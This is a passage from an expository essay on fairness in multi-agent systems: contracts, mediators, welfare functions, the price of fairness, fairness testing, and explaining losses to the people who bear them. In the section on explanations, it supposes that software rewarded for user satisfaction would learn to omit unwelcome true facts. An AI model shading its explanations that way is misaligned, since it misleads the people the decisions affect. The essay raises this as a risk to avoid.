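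Taking turns needs no money. In every 12 mornings, each driver takes the long road 5 times and the short road 7 times, which averages (5 × 70 + 7 × 35)/12 = 49.6 minutes. This requires the same people to travel regularly and someone to keep a record of their turns. Drivers may also be tempted to cheat, since taking the short road out of turn saves 34.5 minutes that morning. If everyone then went back to driving selfishly, the cheat would lose an average of 10.4 minutes on every later morning, and after about four mornings would have lost more time than they saved.

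That threat fails if everyone knows when the arrangement will end. Nobody has a reason to take the long road on the last morning, so nobody can protect future cooperation by taking it the morning before, and so on back to the start. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this problem in games where the agent that moves first has an advantage. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi use a separate learning program to choose who moves first, taking into account what each agent has earned so far. They prove that, under certain conditions and with full knowledge of the environment, the agents and this program settle on the fairest policies. They also point out that strict alternation is not always the fairest rule. In the road example, a turn on the long road is much worse for a driver with a flight to catch than for one with a free morning.

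### Binding contracts between learning agents

An authority has to set a toll, but agents can agree on payments themselves. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let learning agents sign contracts that move reward from one to another. It works like this:

1. One agent proposes a rule that says who pays whom, and how much, for which actions. The payments always add up to zero.
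2. Every other agent can veto it, in which case the game goes ahead unchanged.
3. If all accept, each agent can still act as it likes, but the software makes the payments automatically.

A prisoner's dilemma shows how a contract can make agents cooperate. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. A contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 1.5 leaves both with −1.5 in that case, so each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both should sign, because each expects −1 with the contract and −2 without it. Unlike a designer's fixed rule for sharing rewards, the contract takes effect only if both agents agree to it.

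Christoffersen and colleagues prove that selfish agents who can write sufficiently detailed contracts will reach the highest possible total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one in which no agent could gain by changing its policy at any stage of the game). In general, the contract must be able to depend on the full state of the environment and on everyone's actions, but observing the state is enough if the resulting state always reveals who departed from the plan.

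The total is optimal, but the agent that proposes the contract takes the whole gain by offering the others just enough to make them sign. On the two roads, one driver could propose a contract that left the other 119 as well off as with a 60-minute trip, and collect the entire saving of 1,250 minutes. Limiting the payments would prevent this but might lower the total. Letting several agents make proposals can also break the guarantee of an optimal total, because an agent may then act to improve what it would get if it rejected a later offer.

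One game in the experiments puts an ambulance behind a line of slower cars at a point where lanes merge. Every moment of delay carries a penalty of 100 for the ambulance and 1 for each car. Without payments, no car gains by waiting. The contract lets the ambulance pay each car that is behind it when it gets through, with the amount depending on how far behind the car is. Cars still ahead at that point have to pay the ambulance. Agents with contracts did far better than selfish agents without them, and about as well as a single program that controlled every vehicle.

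In the apple-picking games, agents could pay others for cleaning the river or charge those who picked from a sparse patch. Ordinary training often failed with larger groups, perhaps because agents settled on a poor contract before learning how to respond to the alternatives. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the agents to play under random contracts first and then to choose one. With this method, the groups matched or beat a single controller in nearly every case. But the experimenters had decided in advance which actions a contract could reward, and the software enforced every payment. Real users would need a way to verify what happened and to collect the money.

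### Mediators that act for those who delegate

A mediator is a program that agents can let make their decisions for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and can defect for the delegating agent if only one does. Delegating is then never worse for an agent than defecting, and if both delegate, they get the cooperative outcome.

With three or more agents, some may stay out and profit from those who join. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each of three agents can contribute one unit to a pot, which is doubled and shared equally among all three. If everybody contributes, each has a net gain of 1. A mediator that only maximises its members' total gain will still contribute for two members if the third agent stays out. The outsider then gains 4/3 and the members only 1/3 each, so the outsider has no reason to join.

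To solve this, they train the mediator under two constraints: members must do at least as well as they would outside, and outsiders must do no better than they would as members. In this game, the mediator learns to contribute less often when only two agents have joined. If it contributes three quarters of the time, the outsider's average gain falls to 1, the same as it would get by joining. On a scale where 1 is the best possible, three agents scored 0.65 with the simple mediator and 0.89 with the constrained one. With 25 agents, the scores were 0.01 and 0.82.

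*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions navigation systems as a use for mediators. Suppose a navigation service sends 50 of the 120 drivers down the long road each morning, in turn. If one driver leaves the service and always takes the short road, that driver needs 35 minutes while the members average 49.7. To remove this advantage, the service would have to let the short road fill to 99 cars. The outsider would then need 49.5 minutes, but the average for the other 119 drivers would rise by more than three minutes, to 53.1. The service would not have to carry out this threat if it deterred everyone from leaving, but a real city would always have some drivers outside the service.

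Drivers would also have to join for more than a day at a time, or they would leave whenever their turn on the long road came up. Ivanov and colleagues found a similar effect when three agents played a repeated version of the contribution game. With the constrained mediator, the score was 0.48 if agents could leave at every step and 0.99 if they joined for ten steps at a time.

An existing proof shows that when all agents are interchangeable, some mediator can always achieve the highest total reward while giving each agent a reason to delegate, provided the others do. There is no such guarantee for agents in unequal positions. The experiments used simple games in which the best joint policy was obvious. Training also required access to every agent's reward, including the rewards of agents that didn't delegate, and users who don't trust a service are unlikely to share that information with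 it.

### Language models with contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues compared these arrangements in four social dilemmas, using six language-model agents told to maximise their own points. On a scale where universal defection is 0% and full cooperation is 100%, the agents scored 7% without any of these arrangements. They scored 59% when they played the same partners repeatedly, but only 23% to 32% when partners changed and agents could look up each other's records. They scored 70% with mediators and 80% with contracts. In a simulated population where the more successful models became more common, repeated play, mediators and contracts all came close to 100%.

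Tewolde and colleagues also prove that repeated play, mediators and contracts can each sustain an outcome that every agent prefers to a selfish equilibrium. The optimum on the two roads doesn't meet this condition on any single morning because it leaves fifty drivers worse off, so it also needs payments or turn-taking. The proof doesn't rule out bad equilibria either. In one, every agent rejects the contract and defects because it expects the others to do the same.

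Wyse and colleagues tested six older models on a board game in which two players need each other's coloured chips to cross certain squares. On some boards, one player can reach the goal alone and the other needs help. Without a contract, no model ever left both players on these boards better off than if they had not interacted. When the players could negotiate a contract that the software enforced, the weaker player's score rose by 68%. The stronger player's score did not change significantly, so an agent that signed for the stronger player brought its user no significant gain or loss.

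The form of the contract also mattered. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% of the time with a contract that the software had turned into exact rules. With a contract in ordinary language, which another model interpreted at every move, both reached it only 46% of the time. The agents often treated the written agreement as a reason to refuse further trades, although it rarely covered all the squares they had to cross.

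## Judging whether an agent's loss is acceptable

A contract lets each agent refuse, but the fifty drivers on the long road had no such chance, and neither did Owen, whose fix the team dropped from the release. Somebody else then has to judge whether the loss is acceptable. An assessor can start with a welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's results into a single score, and use it to rank joint policies. The common welfare functions give different answers even for the two roads.

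### Five yardsticks for one morning

Welfare functions take inputs that increase as an agent's outcome improves. Suppose every driver leaves home 100 minutes before work starts, and let u be the minutes to spare on arrival. At the selfish equilibrium, every driver has u = 40. At the system optimum, the 70 short-road drivers have u = 65 and the 50 long-road drivers have u = 30.

| Yardstick | Score | Drivers on the long road in the best plan | Total travel time |
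|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ | 50 | 5,950 minutes |
| Worst-off agent | the smallest u | 0 | 7,200 minutes |
| Nash welfare | u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ | 39 | 6,010.5 minutes |
| α-fair, with α = 2 | the sum of u^(1−α)/(1−α) over all agents | 30 | 6,150 minutes |
| Generalised Gini, with double weight on the worse-off half | w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎ | 35 | 6,062.5 minutes |

The sum of travel times is the same however the minutes are divided among the agents. A comparison based only on the worst-off agent favors the selfish equilibrium, where the longest trip is 60 minutes instead of 70.

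Nash welfare, the product of the agents' results, lies in between, because doubling one agent's result makes up for halving another's. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) use the same measure in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, where they call it proportional fairness. They maximise the sum of the logarithms of the results, which gives the same ranking as the product.

The α-fair family links these three. With α = 0 it is the sum. With α = 1 it becomes the sum of logarithms, which ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off agent counts. An extra minute for an agent that already has u minutes is worth 1/u^α. At the optimum, an extra minute counts equally for every driver if α is 0, but it counts 2.2 times as much for a long-road driver as for a short-road driver if α is 1, and 4.7 times as much if α is 2. The best plan puts 13 drivers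 on the long road at α = 5 and none at α = 11.

The generalised Gini function, which Dodwadmath and Maghsudi list among the popular fairness measures in multi-agent learning, sorts the agents' results from worst to best and takes a weighted sum, in which no result may have a higher weight than the one before it. Equal weights make this equivalent to the plain sum, and putting all the weight on the first result makes it equivalent to the worst-off agent's result.

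Two of the five rankings, Nash welfare and α-fairness with any α above 0, depend on which result counts as zero. If the drivers left home 80 minutes before work instead of 100, the plan with the highest Nash welfare would put 31 of them on the long road rather than 39, even though the roads are the same. The other three rankings don't change when everyone's result changes by the same amount. An assessor who uses Nash welfare therefore has to state and defend the choice of zero.

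### One morning or many

On a single morning, the worst-off yardstick accepts the selfish equilibrium's 1,250 extra minutes, 21% more than the optimum.

If drivers take turns on the long road over many mornings, each driver's average trip falls to 49.6 minutes and the total stays at its lowest. This plan now scores highest on all five yardsticks, because each reaches its maximum when the best possible total is shared equally.

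Dodwadmath and Maghsudi give an even smaller example. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a film and the other a ballet. If they go together, the one who prefers the chosen event gets a reward of 2 and the other gets 1. If they go separately, both get 0. On a single evening, without a coin toss, they can get equal rewards only by going separately. Over ten evenings, if the same person always chose, that person would get 20 and the other 10. If they alternated, each would get 15, and the total would still be 30.

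The judgement therefore depends on the time span, and a longer one isn't automatically better. An average is fair to a driver only if a gain on one day can make up for a loss on another. If a passenger missed a flight on Monday, a quick trip on Tuesday doesn't make up for it. A driver who takes all five turns on the long road first and then moves away has averaged 70 minutes, not the average for the full schedule.

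### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness* (2011), measure what a fairness rule costs as a share of the best achievable total:

price of fairness = (best total − total under the rule) / best total

On one morning, the best total is 6,050 spare minutes. Protecting the worst-off driver reduces the total by 1,250 minutes, or 21%, while maximising Nash welfare reduces it by 60.5 minutes, or 1%. These percentages also depend on the zero point. If drivers were allowed 80 minutes for the trip instead of 100, the same 1,250 minutes would be 34% of the best total.

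A made-up case with ten delivery firms shows how large the loss can be. The firms share six bridges, and only one firm can use a bridge at a time. Six local firms each need a different bridge, while four long-distance firms each need all six at once. A firm's result is the share of the day in which it can operate.

| Rule | Each local firm | Each long-distance firm | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
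| Highest sum | 1 | 0 | 6 | – |
| Highest Nash welfare | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 33% |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 67% |

The price is high because an hour for one long-distance firm takes an hour from six others. Bertsimas and colleagues proved how bad such cases can get when all n agents could achieve the same maximum result if the system served them alone, and when any mixture of two feasible outcomes is also feasible. The price is at most

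1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness, and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for the worst-off rule.

For ten agents, the proportional limit is 46.8% and the worst-off limit is 66.9%, so the bridges come close to the worst-off limit. With three local firms and seven long-distance ones, they would come close to the proportional limit. The two limits rise from 9% and 11% for two agents to 81% and 96% for a hundred. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) describes the worst-off limit as tight, meaning that no lower limit would hold in general. The paper also improves on the proportional limit and covers agents whose maximum results differ.

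These limits describe the worst case, so they are a poor guide to any particular system. The 120 drivers who take turns, for example, lose nothing through fairness. An assessor should look for agents like the long-distance firms, whose share reduces what many others get, and calculate the loss that fairness causes in their case.

The formula also assumes that the best total can be achieved. Bertsimas and colleagues note that researchers had proposed air traffic schedules that could cut the cost of delays dramatically, but most of the proposals went unused. The ostensible reason was fairness, because some airlines might have done worse than under the existing arrangements. If those airlines can block the plan, choosing a fairer schedule with a smaller saving sacrifices nothing, because the larger saving would not have happened.

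### What fairness has cost trained agents

The bounds compare the best possible policies. Learning agents often fail to find these, so a fairness rule can lower their reward much more than the theory suggests, or even raise it.

*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest losses. Its agents plant, ripen and eat berries, and half of them can move only every second turn. The method, fair-PPO, adds to the PPO algorithm a penalty that grows with the gap between the slow and fast agents' rewards, both collected and expected. It cut the gap by up to 50–60%, but at the setting with the smallest gap, the fast agents' rewards fell by 56% and the slow agents' by 53%.

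La Malfa and colleagues describe this as a comparable sacrifice by both groups, but it is hard to see what the sacrifice was for, since the slow agents, which the penalty should have helped, lost more than half of their reward. If the gap is an absolute difference in reward, as the paper defines it, cutting everyone's reward by 55% would also cut the gap by 55% without making the shares any more equal. Some settings for a different fairness measure raised both groups' rewards, by up to 5% for fast agents and 18% for slow ones, but they left much more unfairness by that measure (0.41 and 0.44, compared with 0.25 at the fairest setting). The paper uses "price of fairness" for the change in each group's own reward, so its percentages aren't comparable with the bounds above.

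A policy that leaves every agent worse off would not score best on any of the five yardsticks, but it can score best under a penalty on differences between agents, because that penalty falls when better-off agents lose as well as when worse-off agents gain.

In a simulated hospital, fairness came almost free. Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, trained three agents with different skills to resuscitate a patient, and measured how evenly they shared the work by Jain's index:

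J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

Here x is the number of tasks an agent completes. The index is 1 if all agents complete the same number and 1/n if one agent completes them all. Without a fairness rule, the index averaged 0.33, so one agent was doing practically all the work. Ekpo and colleagues then required an index of at least 0.85. During training, the penalty for falling short grew while the team missed the target and shrank once the team met it. The index rose to 0.93, and the share of successful resuscitations rose from 0.83 to 0.86. Fixed penalties had reached only 0.43 and 0.47.

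Five runs per method are too few to say that fairness improved the success rate, though it evidently did no great harm. The targets are also looser than they sound, since with a target of 0.75 the final index averaged 0.67, despite a reported compliance rate of 99%. Counting tasks treats a minute of chest compressions the same as fetching a mask, so the burden may be uneven even when the counts are equal.

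Xu and colleagues found that training for fairness increased the harvest in Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only while somebody cleans the river. Seven agents trained on the sum of their rewards picked about 40 apples per game by the end of training. Two did the picking, while the rest cleaned or did nothing. Agents trained on proportional fairness picked about 120 and shared them fairly evenly.

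By the sum, 120 apples is also better than 40, so this result is no argument against using the sum as a yardstick. The first team failed to learn its own objective, much as other teams have with a shared reward. A stronger learning algorithm should therefore narrow the gap, and one seems to have done so in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, a later paper by the same researchers. In that paper's Clean Up experiments, the fair methods collected only minimally more apples in total than agents trained on the sum, though a higher α still led to more equal shares.

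Each agent's contribution to the learning signal is divided by its expected return raised to the power α, so with α = 2, an agent with an expected return of 10 apples counts a hundred times as much as one with an expected return of 100. When α was above 1, training depended heavily on whichever agents were learning worst and became unstable. In one case, the number of apples dropped sharply partway through training.

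Both papers apply their fairness formula to an agent's expected return over a whole game. An agent can therefore clean first and pick later without being counted as unfairly treated. But the formula also allows an agent to do very badly in one game if it does well in others that begin the same way. This matters if each game represents someone's only trip to the airport.

Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026), in *The Optimization Trilemma*, separate the average level of discomfort from how evenly people share it, which the formulas above combine. In their electricity example, each household's agent chooses one of ten schedules for the day. The household likes its usual schedule best and finds the other nine uncomfortable to different degrees. The agents minimise a weighted sum of how unevenly the grid is loaded, the average discomfort, and the standard deviation of discomfort between households.

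Putting all the weight on the grid left some households with much more discomfort than others. Putting it all on comfort stopped the agents from coordinating and made the grid less efficient. Putting it all on fairness evened out the discomfort while keeping much of the grid's efficiency. Nikolić and colleagues argue that overburdened households may drop out, which would reduce the efficiency their discomfort was meant to achieve. This is plausible and fits the airline case, but the simulation couldn't test it because its households had no option to leave.

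The third cost, a standard deviation, cannot be interpreted without the second, because a value of zero can mean either that every household keeps its favourite schedule or that all are equally dissatisfied.

### Searching a trained system for hidden burdens

A policy can be fair on average and still treat an agent badly in situations that were rare in training. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) presents a program that looks for such cases by searching for episodes, or complete runs of a task, in which a trained team's rewards are very unequal by Jain's index. In one task, three predators chase a prey, and each loses reward in proportion to its distance from it. If two stay close and end on −10 while the third trails behind and ends on −100, the index is 0.47. Wang and Xie count anything up to 0.80 as a failure in this task. In a foraging task the limit is 0.67, which is the index when two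 agents share the food equally and the third gets none.

The search works like this:

1. The program runs the trained team from thousands of random starting points and records every step.
2. A classifier, trained beforehand on fair and unfair episodes, estimates how likely each recorded episode is to be fair. The program also notes where the agents were nearly indifferent between two actions, because a small push there could change the outcome.
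3. It keeps the fifth of the episodes that look most promising on these two counts.
4. It returns to a random moment in one of them, shifts the agents' positions and speeds a little, and lets the team carry on from there. It also splices together parts of different episodes.
5. It counts a failure only after actually running the episode and measuring the rewards. Then it repeats the search from the most useful cases.

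In the chase, FairTest found an average of 4,523 unfair episodes for independently trained predators and 1,931 for predators trained with QMIX. Random testing found 883 and 433. In a task where agents must cover landmarks, FairTest found 1,127 and 1,055, compared with 84 and 96 for random testing and 546 and 736 for the best rival method. Most of the advantage in the chase came from the choice of episodes in step 3. Without it, the search found 1,046 and 469. The unfair chases with independently trained predators passed through 89% of the cells in a grid of possible situations, so a designer couldn't fix the problem by correcting the predators' behavior in one kind of situation.

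The counts show that unfair episodes exist and that the program is good at finding them, but not how often they would occur in normal use, because the program searches for them and alters the agents' positions as it does so. In the foraging task it reported 20,592 failures, more than the stated budget of 18,000 episodes per run, so dividing failures by episodes would be meaningless.

A low index is also only a reason to look closer, because the trailing predator may be cutting off the prey's escape or may have learned nothing. A high index can hide a lasting burden. At the system optimum on the two roads, Jain's index for travel times is 0.89, above the 0.80 limit, so the system would pass the test every morning even if the same fifty drivers took the long road all year. To catch that, a tester would have to add up each driver's results over many mornings and look at who loses, as well as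 how unequal each morning is. The index also doesn't measure the size of the rewards, so a team that had lost half its reward, like the berry pickers, could score as well as before.

### Three objections to adding up results

Most of the systems described so far have a sum as their objective. Critics can object that results may not be comparable between people. When the thrifty commuter agrees to share a taxi with the hurried one, the thrifty commuter's burden rises by 5 minutes, or by 1 unit of money at that commuter's own rate of exchange. The hurried commuter's burden falls by 10 minutes, or by 10 units of money. The net gain is therefore 5 minutes or 9 units of money, and with other numbers the choice of unit could decide whether there is a gain at all.

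Nash welfare avoids this problem. If changing the unit doubles all of one person's results, every product also doubles and the ranking stays the same. But Nash welfare requires a zero point for each person, and we have seen how much that can matter. For many systems, the objection hardly applies. For example, a company that owns every van in a fleet can compare their minutes directly. The objection is strongest when agents act for different people and nobody has asked those people what a minute is worth to them.

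A second objection is that a tiny gain for the group can justify a large loss for one member. When the long road takes 118 minutes, two drivers lose 58 minutes each to save the group two minutes. In the Sacrifice game, one player gives up everything for one extra point for the group.

A different formula does help here. In the Sacrifice game, Nash welfare is 100 if both cooperate and 0 if one sacrifices. If drivers allow 150 minutes for the trip, Nash welfare is highest when nobody takes the 118-minute road. An assessor who would rather keep the sum can add a limit on individual losses. A limit of 10 minutes compared with the equilibrium would allow the original optimum and rule out the 58-minute loss. But every such protection has a drawback. The worst-off rule would also exclude the original optimum, giving up 1,250 minutes overall to spare fifty people ten minutes each.

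Xu and colleagues illustrate the objection with a kidney. Adding up welfare might require a healthy person to give one to a stranger, because the stranger gains a life and the donor loses much less. They offer this as a reason to prefer proportional fairness, but I doubt—

given how the formula works—that it is one. The stranger is the worst-off person in the story, so proportional fairness and the worst-off rule favour the transplant even more strongly than the sum does. What makes the demand unacceptable is that the donor hasn't agreed to it, and none of the five formulas contains a term for consent.

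The third objection is that the same party may always bear the loss. Rotating the fifty drivers who take the long road leaves the sum unchanged, so the designer can add turn-taking or compensation without losing efficiency. But turn-taking only works if the agents are interchangeable. A car whose possible routes all run through the same congested streets, or the only robot that can lift a table, can't hand its turn to another agent. The designer can then compensate the agent's principal, give up some efficiency for fairness, or accept that the same party will keep losing.

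### Six questions for an assessor

The order of the questions matters because a "no" to either of the first two means the loss is waste, and the designer should remove it rather than justify it.

1. *Is the gain real?* Compare the system objective with and without the loss, over enough repeated runs to rule out chance. The 5 seconds saved in the Saint-Arnoult test would not justify asking anything of anyone.
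2. *Is the loss necessary?* Look for another joint policy with the same total and a smaller loss, or with a slightly lower total and a much smaller loss. On one morning, the plan with the highest Nash welfare spares 11 of the fifty drivers the long road and adds only 1% to total travel time. If an agent is idle, put it to work and see whether the total rises.
3. *Who bears it?* Follow the loss from the agent to its principal. Fifty slow trips are a minor matter for one company that owns all 120 cars, and a different matter for fifty commuters. It also makes a difference whether those commuters were already the worst off.
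4. *How often?* Add up the losses for each principal over a period in which later gains can really make up for earlier losses. For a daily commute that might be a month. For an urgent medical appointment it is one day.
5. *Against which comparison?* A long-road driver's loss can be 10 minutes or 34.5, depending on the comparison. State the comparison next to the figure, and use the same one for those who gain.
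6. *With whose consent?* Find out whether the person who bears the loss knew about it, could have refused, and got anything in return. Darius offered to go without certified gluten-free food, so a cheaper order for the group respects his wishes. Owen made no such offer. The release manager may have had the authority to drop his fix, but that authority has to come from somewhere other than the size of the gain.

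## Explaining the loss to the people who bear it

Owen and the fifty drivers can object to a loss only if somebody tells them that it happened and why. The reason is harder to give than for an agent acting alone. When a navigation app serves one driver, "this is the quickest route" is a complete explanation, because the driver already knows the goal and no one else's interests are involved. For a driver sent down the long road, that explanation would be false. The app chose that road to reduce the total travel time of 120 people, a goal the driver may never have heard of, and the 70 people who benefit are strangers on another road.

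### Explanations chosen to satisfy

In *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019) propose that such explanations should aim to increase the user's satisfaction, taking into account fairness, envy and privacy. Envy here means preferring someone else's outcome to one's own, and privacy limits what one user may learn about another.

In one example, an app suggests that Bob share a taxi with Alice. The ride takes 30 minutes and costs Bob $25, and the taxi drops Alice off first, which annoys him. The app could tell Bob that Alice's stop adds only 5 minutes to his trip, that dropping him first would add 15 minutes to hers, that she is paying $30, or that sharing saves him $10. It could also tell him that she teaches at eight and would be late if he were dropped off first, but that would reveal a stranger's schedule.

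Kraus and colleagues suggest generating a set of possible explanations, then using a learned model of the user to pick the one most likely to raise satisfaction. This makes satisfaction a training reward, but the most pleasing explanation may not be the most informative. A driver on the long road could be told that the trip is 10 minutes longer than it would be if everyone drove selfishly, or that the short road would have saved 34.5 minutes this morning. Both statements are true, but software rewarded for satisfaction would probably learn to leave out the second.

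Kraus and colleagues assume in one example that all explanations are true, and they list truthfulness and concealment among the ethical issues to study. But a rule against false statements would still allow explanations that leave out relevant facts. It would be safer to decide in advance which facts every explanation must contain, and to use people's satisfaction only to choose the wording. They also point out that European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions, and an explanation could satisfy people without providing it.

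### What would happen if the person got their way

A contrastive explanation compares the actual plan with the one the person wanted. *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2023) describes software that generates such explanations automatically from the original optimisation problem, its solution and a question about why the solution lacks some feature. The software makes that feature compulsory, solves the problem again and lists how the two solutions differ.

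Suppose several people share a storage depot, and Alice asks why her bed isn't in it. The best plan that includes her bed leaves out Bob's. Alice values her bed at 2 and Bob values his at 4, so including hers would lower the total value by 2. The short explanation gives only this loss, while the full one mentions both beds.

The designer can have the software find either the best new plan or the one closest to the old plan. In the two-road example, if a long-road driver asks for the short road, the best new plan swaps that driver with another and keeps the total at 5,950 minutes. The closest plan moves only the driver who asked, which raises the total by half a minute.

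The swap shows drivers that they were chosen for no particular reason, since any fifty would have done. An explanation that gives only the half-minute increase makes this arbitrary choice look necessary.

Zehtabi and colleagues tested their explanations on 207 computer science students, who each considered two or three imaginary cases in which the plan was deliberately very bad for them. The students rated their satisfaction with the plan and their desire to complain from 1 to 5, before and after an explanation. Some received only the sentence "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated."

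| Task | Satisfaction: before / after apology / after full explanation | Desire to complain: before / after apology / after full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared depot | 1.52 / 1.58 / 2.77 | 4.32 / 4.11 / 2.97 |
| Dividing up jobs | 1.79 / 1.63 / 2.59 | 3.82 / 4.00 / 2.89 |
| Wedding seating | 1.14 / 1.40 / 2.54 | 4.42 / 4.15 / 3.42 |
| Delivery routes | 2.14 / 2.04 / 2.92 | 3.89 / 3.64 / 2.85 |

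The full explanation helped much more than the apology, but average satisfaction stayed below the midpoint of 3 in every task. Of the explanation studies covered here, this one comes closest to testing whether people accept a loss, but the students lost nothing real and couldn't refuse. They may also have wanted to complain less without agreeing to the loss. No group received a detailed but false explanation, so the study can't show whether people responded to the facts or just to the detail.

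In a second study, with 40 participants, Zehtabi and colleagues compared their contrastive explanations with explanations of what the user could have asked for instead to get the desired result. For the depot, the contrastive explanation reduced the desire to complain from 4.42 to 3.05, and the other kind reduced it to 3.81. For the wedding, satisfaction fell from 3.23 to 3.09 with the contrastive explanation and to 3.00 with the other, although the paper reports its hypothesis about satisfaction as confirmed.

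### Replaying a negotiation

*Why Didn't You Allocate This Task to Them?* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2024) describes software that shows a person who objects to a plan how others would respond to the one they want, using a sequence of imagined offers and refusals. The software needs everyone's true costs for each task, a measure of the team's performance, and the objection.

In one example, two colleagues divide five tasks. One has tasks 2 and 5 and asks to do only task 5. The software replies that this request would fail, that its own next offer of tasks 4 and 5 would fail too, and that the other colleague would then make an offer everyone would have to accept. That offer would leave the first colleague with tasks 2, 4 and 5, which is worse than the original plan.

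Zahedi and colleagues prove that such an explanation always exists for the plans their method proposes, because it chooses plans that would survive this kind of bargaining. The optimum for a single morning on the two roads is not such a plan. If the long-road drivers refused it and talks broke down, they would return to the selfish equilibrium, where their trips are shorter, so a truthful replay of the bargaining would support their objection. The replay would support the optimum only if the drivers took turns on the long road.

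In the user studies, 38 students considered how to divide work in a restaurant kitchen and on a class project, and 40 graduate students considered how to divide work on a research paper. About 84% called the proposed division fair in the kitchen scenario, about 86% in the class project, and 55% in the research paper. Only those who objected saw an explanation. In the kitchen and class project scenarios, they found the replay more convincing than a bare statement that others would refuse or a full list of everybody's costs, but the statistical test used only nine ratings of each explanation.

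*Why not give this work to them?* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020), an earlier version, gives more detail on the research-paper scenario. Eighteen of the 40 students objected. Most of them found the replay understandable and moderately convincing, but six found it only slightly convincing or not convincing at all, mainly because they couldn't follow the cost figures. The other 22 called the division fair, but most overestimated how much work their colleague's task would be for that colleague. Their contentment was therefore based partly on a mistake, which nobody corrected because the system explains itself only to people who object.

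### Describing what learned agents do

Both of those methods start from a central plan. In a team of learning agents, there may be no plan to compare with, only separate policies that each respond to local observations. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain such teams from records of their behaviour:

1. The software notes which agents complete each task, and in what order each agent does its own tasks.
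2. It joins these into one diagram per run, with an arrow between two tasks only if their order is certain.
3. To explain when agents do a task, it compares situations across many runs and looks for the shortest rule that separates those where they completed it from the rest.
4. It turns the rule into a sentence, using "must" for certain conditions and "may" for uncertain ones.

The answer to "Why don't agents 2 and 4 do task C when only task A is finished?" might be that task B may need to be finished too. The software can also list what agents do after a given task. For nine rescue robots with seven tasks, an average diagram had 8 boxes, while separate charts for each robot had 534 in total. The method worked less well for four warehouse robots with 19 tasks. Their actions were so loosely ordered that the answer to a "when" question contained 153 conditions, all uncertain.

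In a study with 20 people, participants answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the diagrams' information and 3.1 with the separate charts. In another study, with 21 people, participants predicted the robots' behaviour better from the new answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions than from answers built from each robot's separate record. They also rated the new answers higher on all seven qualities tested, including satisfaction and trust.

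These studies measured understanding, and all the robots were cooperating. In one test environment, agents open doors for others, so the method might explain that a robot delivers nothing until its teammates have passed. This would help an operator, but a customer whose parcel is late would still not know why that parcel had to wait instead of another.

### Explaining moves between partial rivals

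In *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2025), Orner, Maksimov and colleagues deal with agents that sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete. They use Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe. Their software takes the current position, a proposed move and models of how the players behave, and simulates the next turn many times. It then shows what each player can expect from the move, what the others will probably do, and which pairs of players tend to gain and lose together.

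Of 26 people recruited for the Diplomacy study, 23 passed the checks. After seeing all three kinds of information, 65% became more willing to choose the better of two strategies and none became less willing. Participants also rated their own understanding of how a strategy affects friends and enemies, which rose for 41% and fell for 5%. It rose for 23% when they saw only the other players' probable moves.

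A second study used a game in which three robbery suspects exchange messages and then declare each other innocent or guilty. It kept 33 of 38 recruits. After the explanation, participants moved towards the message with the higher expected payoff in 73% of cases and away from it in 5%.

The explanations helped people choose moves that were good for the player they were advising, and nobody had to accept a worse result for the sake of the others. Giving a driver on the long road a list of what each person can expect would be honest, but it would also show the driver how much they could save by switching and how little each of the others would lose.

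### Scores of an agent's importance

A person could receive a score for their agent's contribution instead of a description of alternatives. Boggess and colleagues cite several methods for calculating such scores, including one based on counterfactual reasoning and one based on Shapley values, which designers of training rewards also use. The methods calculate each agent's score from a joint policy and the team's results when some agents' behaviour is changed or removed.

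Such a score can badly mislead someone who has borne a loss. In the road example, each of the fifty drivers on the long road saved the group time by not taking the short road. If one of them switched, the group's total time would rise by half a minute, so each driver's counterfactual score is half a minute. If all fifty switched, the total would rise by 1,250 minutes, which the Shapley value divides equally, giving each driver a score of 25 minutes. Both scores are correct, but the sacrifice would seem pointless to a driver told that it saved the group half a minute and worth accepting to one told that it saved 25 minutes.

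Neither score shows what the driver gave up. Orner and colleagues also argue that Shapley values are insufficient for games of mixed motives, where payoffs usually belong to individuals and the players may not be a team. Neither they nor Boggess and colleagues tested importance scores for agents on readers. Orner and colleagues ran preliminary experiments with a related method, which estimates how much each unit's movement adds to a Diplomacy strategy, and found the results difficult to interpret.

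### Drivers who were asked to take the longer route

Transport researchers have asked real drivers to lose time for the common good. In *Achieving social routing via navigation apps*, Vosough and Roncoli (2024) surveyed 66 drivers in Helsinki and Amsterdam, asking them to imagine a 20-minute trip and choose the longest detour they would accept to make the city more liveable, to make it safer or to cut emissions. Later, 36 of them used a navigation app that offered the fastest route and a slower one that avoided residential areas or schools.

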